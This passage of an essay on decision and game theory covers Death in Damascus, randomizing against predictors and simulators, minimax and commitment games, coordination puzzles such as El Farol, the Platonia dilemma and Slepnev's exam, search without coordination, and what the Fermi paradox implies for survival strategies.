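| Neither the merchant's coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − Δ |
| The merchant's coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − Δ |
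| Both | 0 | 0 |

If Death can foresee neither the merchant's coin nor an agent's tie-break, the causal decision theorist gets for free the unpredictability that the evidential decision theorist pays for. The evidential decision theorist has no reason to buy the coin if Death can foresee it but not the tie-break. Schwarz gives the evidential decision theorist 0 because her theory allows her to decide on Aleppo, and Death foresees decisions. That is a little harsh, because she considers the cities equally bad and so she too might leave the choice to a tie-break that Death can't foresee.

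The third row is Ahmed's case, which remains awkward for causal decision theory. Schwarz first argues that the theory doesn't recommend indecision there, because in Skyrms's model indecision is no more stable than any decision. In that model, the agent compares each act with the value of her present state of mind. If Death can foresee the tie-break, being undecided means certain death, so staying, riding and buying the coin all look better. But she can't settle on the coin either. Once she is certain that she will toss it, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival without the fee.

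The same reasoning casts doubt on the balance point in the original story. If a man knows that Death can foresee how he will break the tie, he values being undecided at about −$0.50, while either act looks worth $499.50. He therefore has a strong reason to leave the balance point, but there is no other state in which he can settle.

Schwarz sees some appeal in this. Suppose the merchant demands both arms in exchange for the coin. Someone confident of making the trade would believe that Death was equally likely to be in either city. They would then expect the same chance of survival if they rode to Aleppo without the coin, and they would keep their arms. But Death also foresees last-minute changes of mind, so the man who rides off with his arms will find Death in Aleppo. Schwarz suggests that decision theory may offer no guidance when no choice is stable, or that it may need a further rule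 for ranking unstable choices. By the measure he considers, tossing the coin is the best unstable choice.

### What Levinstein and Soares say about randomizing

Levinstein and Soares think the man clearly ought to buy the coin, and functional decision theory recommends buying it too. If his procedure produces "stay" or "ride", Death will have predicted it, but if it produces "buy", Death can only guess. If his life is worth $1,000, any fee below $500 is worth paying.

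They make no such claim for the mental coin in their main example, because a Death who couldn't foresee it would not be a nearly perfect predictor. In that example, a functional decision theorist neither randomizes nor escapes. They treat Ahmed's coin as a counterexample only to Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of causal decision theory, and allow that another version might recommend buying it.

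Their more general counterexample doesn't involve randomizing. In Death on Olympus, the agent can stay in Damascus, travel free to Aleppo or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Survival is worth $1,000. An agent who dies on Olympus gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501, so dying there leaves the agent $500 better off after the cost of the climb.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
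|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing pays less than going to either city, so a causal decision theorist never climbs and dies in one of the cities with nothing. Evidential and functional decision theorists climb. Because the predictor is perfect, Death still meets them at the top, but they get $500.

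### Knowing one's own mind

Some evidential decision theorists have tried to show that a sufficiently self-aware agent would agree with the causal verdict. Ellery Eells proposed the metatickle defence. Suppose that a gene causes both lung cancer and a taste for cigarettes, and that smoking itself is harmless. A woman who notices that she has the taste already has evidence that she carries the gene. Smoking would give her no further evidence, so even an evidential decision theorist can smoke.

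The metatickle is a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Let *T* be that description, *A* the act and *S* the state of the world. According to the metatickle defence, *P*(*S* | *A* and *T*) = *P*(*S* | *T*), so an agent who knows *T* learns nothing more about *S* from her act. She therefore takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent who knew *T* would learn nothing about Death's location from deciding to flee, and would face the same instability as a causal decision theorist.

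Khan examined a later version by Simon Huttegger, in which the agent acquires this self-knowledge while deliberating. As the agent becomes more inclined towards the act that looks better, her choice gradually stops giving her evidence about the prediction. In Newcomb's problem she ends up taking both boxes, whatever the details of the model. In Death in Damascus the result depends on those details, and under one plausible model deliberation gives no firm answer. Khan considers the assumptions needed to reconcile evidential and causal decision theory in that case more questionable.

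Eells also assumed that an act is linked to the state of the world only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If Death can predict how a man who is indifferent between his options will break the tie, Death must know something about him besides his beliefs and desires. The man could then know all his beliefs and desires and still learn where Death is from his choice.

Causal decision theorists reply that learning where Death is differs from affecting where he is. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow illustrates this with two boxes that always hold the same amount as each other. Both contain $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take the left one, and $10 if he expected the right. Taking the left box is better news, and an evidential decision theorist would pay up to $90 to take it. But a friend who could look inside would see that the payment bought nothing. Gallow thinks people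 prefer the left box because they confuse control over what they should believe with control over the world, and he advises them to imagine the choice as a better-informed onlooker would see it.

An onlooker who could see whether Death was in Aleppo or Damascus would tell the man to choose the other city. The onlooker would not tell him to buy Ahmed's coin, because that would cut his chance of survival from 100% to 50%. This is probably the best argument for refusing the coin. Its weakness is that the man has to act without the onlooker's information. If he refuses the coin and picks a city himself, Death will almost certainly have foreseen which one.

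Gallow's main subject is foreknowledge, meaning knowledge caused by the future event it is about. He imagines an oracle who sees the future the way other people remember the past. On Christmas Eve there are two gifts under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The oracle announces that the toy is in the gift you will put a decorative sticker on. Santa has already packed the gifts, though you may still be tempted to put the sticker on your own. Gallow holds the gifts' contents fixed when he asks what a different choice would have brought about, and he argues that foreknowledge raises no new problem for causal decision theory.

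The entries in Death's appointment book are predictions from evidence available weeks earlier, so they aren't foreknowledge in this sense. The difference matters if the agent decides by tossing a coin. An oracle who could see tomorrow's toss would know how even a truly random coin would land, but a predictor who works only from past evidence would not.

### How a predictor could work

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that the disputes over Newcomb's problem have lasted because philosophers rarely say how the predictor makes its predictions. He describes two methods, statistics and simulation, and thinks they call for different choices.

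A statistical predictor sorts people into groups and looks up what each group usually does. The theories can disagree even if he is not very accurate. If he is right with probability *R*, taking one box yields an average of $1,000,000 × *R*, and taking both yields an average of $1,000,000 × (1 − *R*) plus $1,000. Taking one box yields more on average whenever *R* is above 0.5005.

Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading, diet and perhaps in how they approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor is right 80% of the time and may be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A participant can't tell which of these facts links her choice to his prediction. Neal argues that she should take both boxes anyway, because that would clearly be best if she knew the exact chain of causes, whatever it was. Ahmed rejects this kind of inference.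 He holds that once the agent learns the causes, her choice stops being evidence about the box, so taking both boxes could be rational then without having been rational before.

If Neal is right, a man who faces a statistical Death should also reason causally, and he may be able to save himself. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty. Similarly, if a man knew that Death had classed him with the merchants of Damascus and that they nearly always flee, he could survive by staying at home.

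A predictor that relies on statistics won't be right 9,999 times in 10,000, because some people change their minds when an old memory surfaces or a pencil breaks while they are doing a sum. Neal argues that to foresee such choices, the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail, along with the room she is sitting in. No current technology comes close to doing this.

Neal assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation would be conscious. If so, a participant deciding what to do can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. The possible gain far outweighs the possible loss, so even a causal decision theorist takes one box. Someone who thinks simulations can't be conscious will know she is real, and Neal thinks she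 should treat the prediction like a statistical one.

The same uncertainty doesn't save the man in Damascus. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to be himself or Death's simulation of him. If he is the simulation, his choice determines where Death will wait, and if he is real, he survives only by choosing the city where Death isn't. Either way, the real man lives only if the two choose differently, so a causal decision theorist wants to do the opposite of his copy. His decision is as unstable as before, with the balance point at 0.49975 instead of 0.4995. He will die because a faithful copy breaks the tie the same way he does.

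A random draw could make the participant and her simulation choose differently, if the simulation doesn't reproduce the draw. Neal warns that some draws only seem random. For example, a participant might decide to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She won't know the result until she has done the addition, but her simulation will do the same addition and get the same result.

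Nozick excluded randomizing from Newcomb's problem by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty if the participant lets chance decide. Neal finds this as arbitrary as penalizing anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. The rule also makes the predictor's job easier, since he has to foresee only that the participant will use a coin, not how it will land. Death can't penalize randomizing this way, because he would have to wait in both cities at once.

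Without the penalty, a predictor can have a good record even if he knows nothing about the draw. Neal supposes that half of all participants have an 80% chance of taking one box and the other half have a 20% chance. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart and always predicts the likelier act will be right 80% of the time. But a participant in the first group knows that the predictor has predicted one box. He will be right if her draw tells her to take one box and wrong if it tells her to take both.

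Randomizing may even be the best plan against a predictor who runs several somewhat unreliable simulations to improve his forecast. Suppose he runs 101 simulations, each of which reproduces the participant's plan but makes its own random draw, and he fills the opaque box if most of them take one box. If she plans to take one box with 80% probability, the million will almost certainly be there, and one time in five she will also take the extra $1,000. Her plan is worth about $200 more on average than always taking one box. A Death who relied on such simulations would learn how likely the man was to flee, but not whether he would.

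## Game theory of announced and shared plans

If the man announced how likely he was to flee, Death wouldn't need simulations to find out. According to game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, the man often loses nothing by announcing this. Game theory also covers cases, unlike the one in Damascus, where agents who reason alike can ruin a good plan by all following it.

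### Publishing the odds

Suppose a man can hide from a pursuer in a cave or a barn, and the pursuer has time to search only one. If the pursuer searches the place where the man is hiding, the man dies. Otherwise, he is certain to survive in the cave but has only a 60% chance in the barn, because it is so cold. The table shows his chance of survival for each case.

| | Pursuer searches the cave | Pursuer searches the barn |
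|---|---|---|
| The man hides in the cave | 0 | 1 |
| The man hides in the barn | 0.6 | 0 |

When neither side randomizes, the man's survival depends heavily on who knows the other's choice. If the pursuer foresees which refuge the man will pick, the man dies. If the man foresees where the pursuer will search, he has a 60% chance of surviving, because the pursuer does best to search the cave and leave him the barn.

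Now let the man use a random plan that sends him to the cave with probability *q*. If the pursuer searches the barn, the man survives with probability *q*. If the pursuer searches the cave, the man survives with probability 0.6(1 − *q*). A pursuer who knows *q* will search wherever the man's chance is lower, so the man should make the two chances equal:

*q* = 0.6(1 − *q*)

1.6*q* = 0.6

*q* = 0.375

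He then survives 37.5% of the time wherever the pursuer looks. He uses the cave, the safer refuge, less often than the cold one because the pursuer has more reason to search it. If he chose each half the time, the pursuer would always search the cave and the man's chance of survival would fall to 30%.

If the pursuer searches the cave at random 62.5% of the time, the man survives 37.5% of the time in either refuge, so he can't do better than the 37.5% chance he can guarantee himself. John von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) explains why the two figures match. In any game with a finite number of options where one player gains exactly what the other loses, the best average result one player can guarantee with a random plan equals the lowest that the other player can hold him to.

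The man can therefore make his odds public. Knowing them doesn't help a pursuer, because both searches are equally likely to find him.

This holds only for the best odds. If the pursuer habitually searches the cave 80% of the time, the man could always hide in the barn and survive with probability 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. But he would have to keep that plan secret, because a pursuer who heard of it would go straight to the barn. The published odds give him a 37.5% chance of survival against either pursuer.

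### Reading the draw

Publishing the result of the draw is fatal. Between a draw that stays hidden and one that everybody sees, there are draws that may leak. Suppose the man chooses at equal odds among *n* equally safe refuges, and the pursuer has a chance *r* of reading the draw in time and otherwise learns nothing about it. To survive, the man needs the pursuer to miss the draw and then to guess wrong:

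chance of survival = (1 − *r*)(1 − 1/*n*)

With two refuges and no leak, this is the even chance that Ahmed's coin gives. With ten refuges and a 20% risk of a leak, the man survives 72% of the time. Ninety more refuges would raise that only to 79%, while halving the risk of a leak would raise it to 81%. However many refuges he has, his chance can't exceed 1 − *r*. The same factor applies to the cave and the barn, where a 20% risk of a leak cuts his chance from 37.5% to 30% without changing the best odds for choosing between them.

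A leak that affects only one of the acts changes how often the man should choose each. Suppose Damascus and Aleppo are equally safe, and Death's spies notice half of all journeys to Aleppo before Death has to choose a city. If the spies see nothing, Death has some evidence that the man stayed in Damascus. The man can cancel this evidence by fleeing two times in three. The spies then catch him on the road a third of the time. In the remaining cases he is equally likely to be in either city, so Death finds him half the time, and he survives a third of the time overall. If he fled only half the time, Death would wait in Damascus whenever the spies saw nothing, and the man would survive only a quarter of the time.

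### Plans that survive full disclosure

Always hiding in the barn works only while the pursuer doesn't know about the habit. Choosing a hiding place at random, with published odds, works only if the pursuer doesn't know the result of the draw. A third kind of plan improves the man's chances even when the pursuer knows exactly where he is.

Suppose he digs a cellar under the cave, so that he survives a search of the cave 30% of the time. Under the best random plan, he now hides in the cave 46% of the time and has a 46% chance of survival. If a better cellar lets him survive 70% of searches, he should always hide in the cave, because his chance in the barn is never more than 60%. He can tell the pursuer where he will hide and still have at least a 70% chance of survival. Always hiding in the cave becomes the best plan once his chance of surviving a search there exceeds 60%, his chance of surviving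 undisturbed in the barn.

The cellar works this way only if the pursuer can't counter it. If he could bring a lamp and dogs after hearing about it, the man would be relying on secrecy again. A plan may also combine the three. A man with the weaker cellar gains from digging it whether or not the pursuer knows, but part of his 46% still depends on the draw.

### When an announcement helps

In hide-and-seek, announcing a plan is at best harmless to the hider, because the seeker loses whatever the hider gains. When the two sides' interests partly overlap, an agent may gain by being predictable.

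Suppose a tram operator's passengers decide whether to buy a $2 ticket based on how likely they think an inspection is. The operator is the agent and the passengers are the predictors. Checking a passenger costs the operator $1, and the $20 fine for riding without a ticket goes to the city. By the time an inspector can board, passengers have already bought a ticket or not, so checking them would only lose the operator money. The operator therefore never checks. Passengers foresee this, so nobody buys a ticket and the operator earns nothing.

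Now suppose the operator publicly commits to checking 11% of passengers at random. Riding without a ticket then costs $2.20 on average, so passengers buy a ticket, and the operator earns $2 minus 11 cents for inspections, or $1.89 per passenger. The operator still has to keep the random selection secret. If passengers could find out which trams carried inspectors, they would buy tickets only on those, and the operator's earnings would drop to 11 cents per passenger.

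This is a Stackelberg game, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described in 1934 how a firm can gain by committing to a level of production before its rival. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) gives the general result for random plans. It considers games in which two players would ordinarily choose at the same time, but one of them, the leader, commits to a random plan before the other replies. In all but exceptional games, the leader's payoff is at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium of the original game (a pair of plans that neither player could improve on by changing alone). It is also at least as high as the leader could get if a mediator privately advised both players what to do.

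The exceptions come from ties. At exactly 10%, the tram passengers would be indifferent between paying and not paying, and the operator's earnings would depend on which they chose. In such games the leader's payoff may fall anywhere within a range, and von Stengel and Zamir compare whole ranges. Their later paper, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), proves the advantage for a wider class of games. When the players' interests are exactly opposed, the advantage is zero, which again follows from the minimax theorem.

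Commitment helps only if others believe it. The operator could save money on any day by sending the inspectors home, and passengers who suspected this would stop paying. A random plan is also hard to verify because any single act is consistent with almost any odds, though regular passengers could compare a year of inspections with the promised 11%. The man in the cave doesn't have this problem, since his odds protect him whether or not the pursuer believes them.

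### A forecast that everyone shares

Agents can also defeat themselves when no pursuer is involved. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to a bar, modeled on El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them go. They can't confer, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

If all 100 people expect 30 to go, they all go, but if they expect 80, nobody does. Attendance drops from 100 to zero when the shared forecast passes 60, much as the lone man's decision switched when the announced probability of his fleeing reached 50%. Better forecasting can't help them as long as they all use the same method, because they would all respond to its forecast in the same way and make it wrong.

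Arthur simulated the bar with several dozen simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" and "the same as five weeks ago". He gave each simulated person a random handful. Each person tracked how accurate their rules had been and acted on the best one. Average attendance settled at 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and about 60% forecast fewer, although which rules these were kept changing. Regular cycles didn't last, because if attendance had been high every third week, people expected a crowd the next time and stayed away.

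Once the simulation began, nobody chose at random. People made different choices because they held different sets of rules. Arthur notes that a random plan, in which each person expects a quiet night with probability 0.6, would give the same split, and that nobody could gain by abandoning it alone. He leaves open what would happen if everyone held the same set of rules. They would all see the same track records and choose the same best rule, so the bar would be either full or empty every week unless there was a tie.

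Arthur records in *The El Farol Bar Problem* that Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalized the puzzle in 1997 as the Minority Game, in which each player picks one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Unlike hide-and-seek, both games can have many winners each round, so the players only have to avoid all doing the same thing.

### Identical machines in a ring

People at El Farol can't talk to one another, but communication doesn't always help identical agents act differently. Suppose several computers sit in a ring and each exchanges messages with its two neighbours. The computers have no names, run the same program and start in the same state. To choose a leader, exactly one of them must declare itself leader. As Aspnes explains in *Leader election*, Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that this is impossible if the program uses no randomness.

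Another set of lecture notes, also titled *Leader Election*, goes through the proof for machines that work in step. All the machines start in the same state, so in the first round they send and receive the same messages, do the same calculation and end in the same state. The same happens in every later round, so if one machine ever declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same moment. This is true even if each machine is given the total number of machines, and however many messages they exchange.

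The ring matters because all its positions are alike. If the machines formed a star, the central machine, connected to all the others, could detect that it had more neighbours and declare itself leader.

Random draws can also break the tie if each machine makes its own. Each machine draws a number and passes it round the ring. If only one has the highest number, it becomes leader. Otherwise, the machines tied for highest draw again. The machines must know how many of them are in the ring, so that each can tell when its number has gone all the way round. Two machines that draw only 0 or 1 break the tie in the first round half the time and need two rounds on average. The tie could in theory last forever, but the probability of that is zero.

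### One telegram from twenty people

In Douglas Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, published in 1983, the players may not communicate and have only one chance. A trillionaire writes to 20 people and offers a billion dollars to whichever of them sends him a telegram, but he pays nothing unless exactly one does.

Hofstadter supposed that they are all perfectly rational and know that whatever reasoning convinces one of them will convince the rest. Then a plan without a draw is bound to fail, because either all 20 send a telegram or none of them does. Instead, each could roll a 20-sided die and send a telegram only on a 1. There are 20 people who might be the only sender. Each sends with probability 1/20, and the other 19 all hold back with probability (19/20)^19, so the chance of success is

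20 × (1/20) × (19/20)^19 ≈ 0.377

or about 38%. About 36% of the time nobody sends a telegram, and 26% of the time two or more people do. No other shared probability does better. If each of them sent a telegram with probability 1/10, they would succeed only 27% of the time. In larger groups, where each of *n* people acts with probability 1/*n*, the chance declines very slowly towards 37%.

If the group had an agreed list, the first person on it would send the telegram and the group would succeed every time. Without a list, they have to rely on the die, and their success rate falls by 62 percentage points to 38%.

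The plan also assumes that each person wants someone to win, no matter who. If each of them wants only to win the money personally, they have no reason to follow the die, because sending a telegram is free and nobody can win without sending one. All 20 then send telegrams, and nobody wins the billion.

### Slepnev's exam

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev proposed a similar puzzle in the comments on the online post *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, and Turchin and Yampolskiy quote it in a paper of the same title. You are the second student to take an exam whose only question is which fruit the examiner is thinking of. You know that the first student was as smart as you and failed. That student probably said "apple", so you should say something else.

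During the discussion, Slepnev first thought that students might have a reason to randomize because they don't know their order, then argued that they couldn't, and finally withdrew that argument as mistaken. He had reasoned that a student's chance of being right is the average of her chances with each answer, weighted by how often she gives it. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so some single fruit must be at least as good as any mixture. This would be correct if one student's plan could change while the other's stayed fixed. But both students are in the same position and will reach the same plan, so changing the plan changes what both of them do.

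Suppose the answer is "apple" with probability 0.5, "pear" with probability 0.3 and "plum" with probability 0.2. Two students know this, but neither knows who goes first, and they want at least one of them to be right. If both say "apple", they succeed 50% of the time, and the second guess adds nothing. If they draw their answers at random and independently, they sometimes cover two answers.

Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the probabilities with which each student says "apple", "pear" and "plum". A slightly higher chance of saying "apple" helps only if "apple" is right and the other student doesn't say it, which has probability 0.5(1 − *x*₁). For "pear" the figure is 0.3(1 − *x*₂), and for "plum" it is 0.2(1 − *x*₃). If one of these were higher than another, both students could improve the plan by shifting some probability towards it. In the best plan all three are therefore equal to some number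 *c*:

1 − *x*₁ = *c*/0.5

1 − *x*₂ = *c*/0.3

1 − *x*₃ = *c*/0.2

The left-hand sides add up to 2, because the three probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand sides add up to 31*c*/3, so *c* is 6/31. Each student should say "apple" with probability 19/31, "pear" with probability 11/31 and "plum" with probability 1/31, or about 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03. At least one of them is then right 61% of the time.

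Randomizing matters more than getting the exact odds right. Students who toss a fair coin between "apple" and "pear" succeed 60% of the time, and so do students who give each answer as often as it is right. But the draws have to be independent. If both students used the same table of random numbers and started at the same line, they would always give the same answer and succeed only 42% of the time, which is worse than if both said "apple". An agent that shares a plan with copies of itself therefore has to make sure that its pseudo-random draws are independent of theirs.

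Like the man in hide-and-seek, the students can announce their odds freely. If one student follows the best plan, the chance that at least one of them is right is 61% whatever the other says, so neither can gain by departing from the plan alone. Announcing an actual draw would help the students, whereas in hide-and-seek it hurts the man. If the second student overheard the first one's answer, she could give the most likely of the remaining answers, and they would succeed almost 80% of the time.

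If they know their order, they don't need a draw. The first says "apple" and the second says "pear", so they succeed exactly 80% of the time. Slepnev's rule for this case is that a student who comes after *N* others should give the (*N*+1)th most likely answer. The rule works only if the earlier students knew their places too. If the second student knows her place but the first didn't know his, she can't be sure that he said "apple". If he followed the best plan for students who don't know their order and failed, each of the three answers is equally likely to be right.

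### The general formula

Slepnev guessed that there was probably a nice formula but didn't work it out. The argument for two students extends to any number *k*. Extra probability on an answer helps only if the answer is right and the other *k* − 1 students all miss it, so the best plan makes *p*(1 − *x*)^(*k* − 1) the same for every answer it uses, where *p* is the probability that the answer is right and *x* is the probability of giving it. Define a weight for each answer,

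*w* = 1/*p*^(1/(*k* − 1))

If the plan uses *m* answers and their weights add up to *S*, then

*x* = 1 − (*m* − 1)*w*/*S*

If this gives a negative probability for the least likely answer, the students should drop that answer and recalculate. With two students, the weights are 2, 3.33 and 5, and the formula gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03.

*Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (Collet and Korman, 2018) derives the same formula for animals that spread out over patches of food. Collet and Korman proved that no other plan shared by independent players covers as much value on average, and that this plan always achieves more than 63% of what full coordination could. The two students achieve about 77%.

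With more students, the best probabilities become more even. Three students should say "apple", "pear" and "plum" with probabilities of about 0.48, 0.33 and 0.18, and they succeed 73% of the time. With 20 students, each probability is close to one third. Somebody will then almost certainly say "apple", so a student adds more by saying "plum" in case nobody else does.

### Searching without coordination

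The exam allows each student one answer. Searchers who can keep looking face a longer version of the same problem, which computer scientists have studied because searchers who don't need to communicate also don't depend on one another. *Parallel Search with no Coordination* (Korman and Rodeh, 2017) considers several searchers looking for a treasure in a row of boxes. They all know how likely each box is to hold it. Each searcher opens one box per round, and all follow the same program but make independent random draws. They can't tell one another what they have found until one of them finds the treasure.

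Korman and Rodeh found the program with the shortest average search, and Collet and Korman point out that its first round is the exam formula. In Korman and Rodeh's example, two searchers look for a treasure that is in one of three boxes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In the first round, each searcher opens the first box with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Neither opens the third box yet, because it is too unlikely to hold the treasure. In the second round, each opens the third box with probability 5/11 and otherwise opens whichever of the first two they haven't tried. In the third round, each opens their one remaining box.

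Two searchers who choose boxes by independent random draws need about 1.46 rounds on average. If both opened the boxes in order of likelihood, they would need 1.67, the same as one searcher alone. If they could divide the boxes between them, they would need only 1.17. Independent draws give the pair a little over two fifths of what they would gain from coordination.

The first work in this series assumed much less knowledge. Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, supposed that an adversary hides the treasure somewhere in an endless row of boxes, and that the searchers know only that the earlier boxes are more urgent. A single searcher opens them in order. The best that *k* uncoordinated searchers can do is to find a distant treasure faster by a factor of

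(*k*/4)(1 + 1/*k*)²

The formula gives a speedup of 9/8 for two searchers, 4/3 for three and about 5.5 for twenty. Twenty coordinated searchers would be 20 times as fast as one. The speedup without coordination is always at least a quarter of the speedup with it.

A very simple program achieves this. For their first two boxes, each of the *k* searchers picks at random among the first *k* + 1. For the next two, they pick among the first 2(*k* + 1), then among the first 3(*k* + 1), and so on, never opening the same box twice. Fraigniaud and colleagues proved that no uncoordinated program has a better speed-up. The hider in their problem is a limited predictor, since the searchers' speed is guaranteed even if the hider knows their program and chooses the worst distant box for it. Publishing the program doesn't slow the searchers because their random draws stay private.

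Lack of coordination slows a search less if nobody chose the hiding place to thwart the searchers. Korman and Rodeh (2016) found in *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* that it then slows large groups by a factor of about three instead of four. They calculated in the later paper that this factor falls to about two when every box in a limited set is equally likely to hold the treasure.

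Coordination carries a risk that these figures leave out. If two searchers agree to take the odd and even boxes and one breaks down, the other may never find the treasure. A mistake can be just as bad. If one searcher mistakenly lists an extra box, both may go on forever opening boxes that the other has already checked, while half of the later boxes stay shut. Fraigniaud and colleagues' program tolerates small mistakes of this kind without slowing down over long searches. If some searchers break down, the rest still search the whole row, and the group can plan for this by running the program designed for fewer searchers.

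### When each student wants the credit

So far the two students have cared only that at least one of them gets the answer. If each instead cares only about being right herself, and earns a prize for a correct answer whatever the other does, she should say "apple", and the chance that at least one of them is right falls back to 50%.

The exam could also end with the first correct answer, so that the second student sits it only if the first one failed. This changes what a selfish student should do, because being in the exam room is some evidence that "apple" has already failed. She is equally likely to be first or second. If she is first, "apple" wins with probability 0.5. If she is second, it can win only if the other student didn't say it. On average, "apple" wins with probability 0.5(1 − *x*₁/2), and the same expression applies to the other answers with their own probabilities.

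If the other student always said "apple", "apple" would be worth 0.25 to her and "pear" 0.3, so she would switch to "pear". But if both always said "pear", "apple" would become the better answer again. The two are worth the same when each student says "apple" with probability 7/8 and "pear" with probability 1/8. "Plum" isn't worth saying. When selfish students randomize this way, at least one of them is right 56% of the time. That is better than if both always said "apple", but students with a common aim could reach 61% by saying "apple" less often.

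Collet and Korman's main result is that changing the reward can close this gap. Under their "Judgment of Solomon" rule, a student who is the only one to give the right answer gets the whole prize, and if both are right, neither gets anything. "Apple" is then worth 0.5(1 − *x*₁) to a selfish student. The group's best plan makes this same value equal across answers, so even selfish students settle on 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03.

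| Rule for a student's reward | "Apple" | "Pear" | "Plum" | Chance that somebody is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prize for every right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Prize for the first right answer only | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 | 56% |
| Prize only if the other student is wrong | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 61% |
| As above, but each loses half a prize if both are right | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 60% |

Collet and Korman proved that the third rule leads selfish players to the group's best shared plan for any number of players and any set of values. They also showed that the plan is stable in a population, meaning that a small group of players who tried something else would do worse than everyone around them. Every other rule that scales the reward by the number of players who collide fails to produce the best plan for some set of values. A harsher penalty can also fail, as the last row of the table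 shows, because it makes the students avoid "apple" more often than is good for them as a pair.

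## What the absence of alien civilizations implies for our own plans

In Slepnev's exam, a student can tell which answer to avoid because she knows that someone as smart as her has already failed. The apparent absence of alien civilizations may give us a similar hint. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), and the galaxy is roughly 100 times that age. Any species able to travel between the stars has had plenty of time to get here, yet we see no trace of one. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was.

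If a late filter explains the absence of alien civilizations, it still lies ahead of us. In a lecture described in a 2020 blog report, *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future*, the economist James Miller compared our position to that of someone about to climb a mountain who believes that every previous climber died in the attempt.

### Counting the survivors

If the filter is late, civilizations almost never adopt a strategy that saves them. Shulman infers that our adopting a strategy is strong evidence that it won't work, just as the man's choice of a city is evidence that Death is there. To expect success, we would have to think the strategy very good on its merits and be very confident that we were highly unusual in adopting it or anything as good.

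We can put a number on "highly unusual". Suppose *N* civilizations reach our stage, at most a share *s* of them survives, and a share *f* adopts the plan. There are then *fN* adopters and at most *sN* survivors. Even if every survivor is an adopter,

an adopter's average chance of survival ≤ *sN*/*fN* = *s*/*f*

If one civilization in a million survives and one in ten adopts the plan, an adopter's chance of surviving is at most 1 in 100,000. An adopter can have even odds only if at most two civilizations in a million adopt the plan.

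The share *f* has to include civilizations that adopt a different but equally good plan. If ten equally good plans each have one adopter per million civilizations, at most one of those ten adopters survives, so each has at most a 10% chance. Inventing a new plan therefore doesn't help much if other civilizations often invent equally good ones.

This argument doesn't make any plan less effective. Suppose that adopting a plan multiplies a civilization's chance of survival by 100, and that one civilization in ten adopts it. If one civilization in a million survives overall, an adopter's chance is about 1 in 109,000 and everyone else's is about 1 in 10.9 million. The plan is excellent even though nearly every civilization that adopts it fails, a combination Shulman allowed for. The argument doesn't favour doing nothing either. If nine civilizations in ten do nothing, their average chance of survival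 is at most 1 in 900,000.

Shulman thought we might be unusual enough if only some bizarre fluke had made the plan possible, but not because of common features, among which he counted awareness of the Great Filter. If we are typical, the fact that we thought of the plan is strong evidence that others would too. Suppose we start with a 1% chance that only one civilization in a million would think of it, and a 99% chance that one in ten would. Our thinking of it was 100,000 times more likely if the idea is common, so the chance that it is rare falls from 1% to about 1 in 10 million.

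A physical fluke would be better evidence. Suppose the plan needed a mineral that geologists had good reason to expect on only one planet in a million. Then *f* couldn't exceed one in a million, and the bound would no longer limit our chances, though we would still have to judge whether the plan was any good.

### Plans that others have probably tried

Unlike the man in the cave, a civilization facing a late filter doesn't have to care who hears about its plan, at least if the filter is a natural or technological hazard and not a hostile neighbour. The same share of other civilizations would adopt the plan whether we published it or kept it secret, because that share depends on how easily they could have thought of it themselves.

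In a passage that Turchin and Yampolskiy quote from *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*, Miller and Felton (2017) argue that earlier civilizations most probably tried the plans with the lowest cost, the fewest side effects and the best apparent chance of success. The Fermi paradox should therefore make us less inclined to choose such plans.

How much the absence of alien civilizations should change our plans depends on how many earlier attempts we suspect. Suppose an obvious plan has an 80% chance of being sound and an obscure one has a 30% chance. A sound plan saves nine in ten of the civilizations that adopt it, and an unsound plan saves none. If one earlier civilization certainly tried the obvious plan and left no trace, the chance that the plan is sound falls to 29%. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone tried the obscure plan, its chance of being sound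 falls only to 28%. A single failure of the obvious plan therefore makes the two almost equally attractive, and a second would cut the obvious plan's chance of being sound to 4%.

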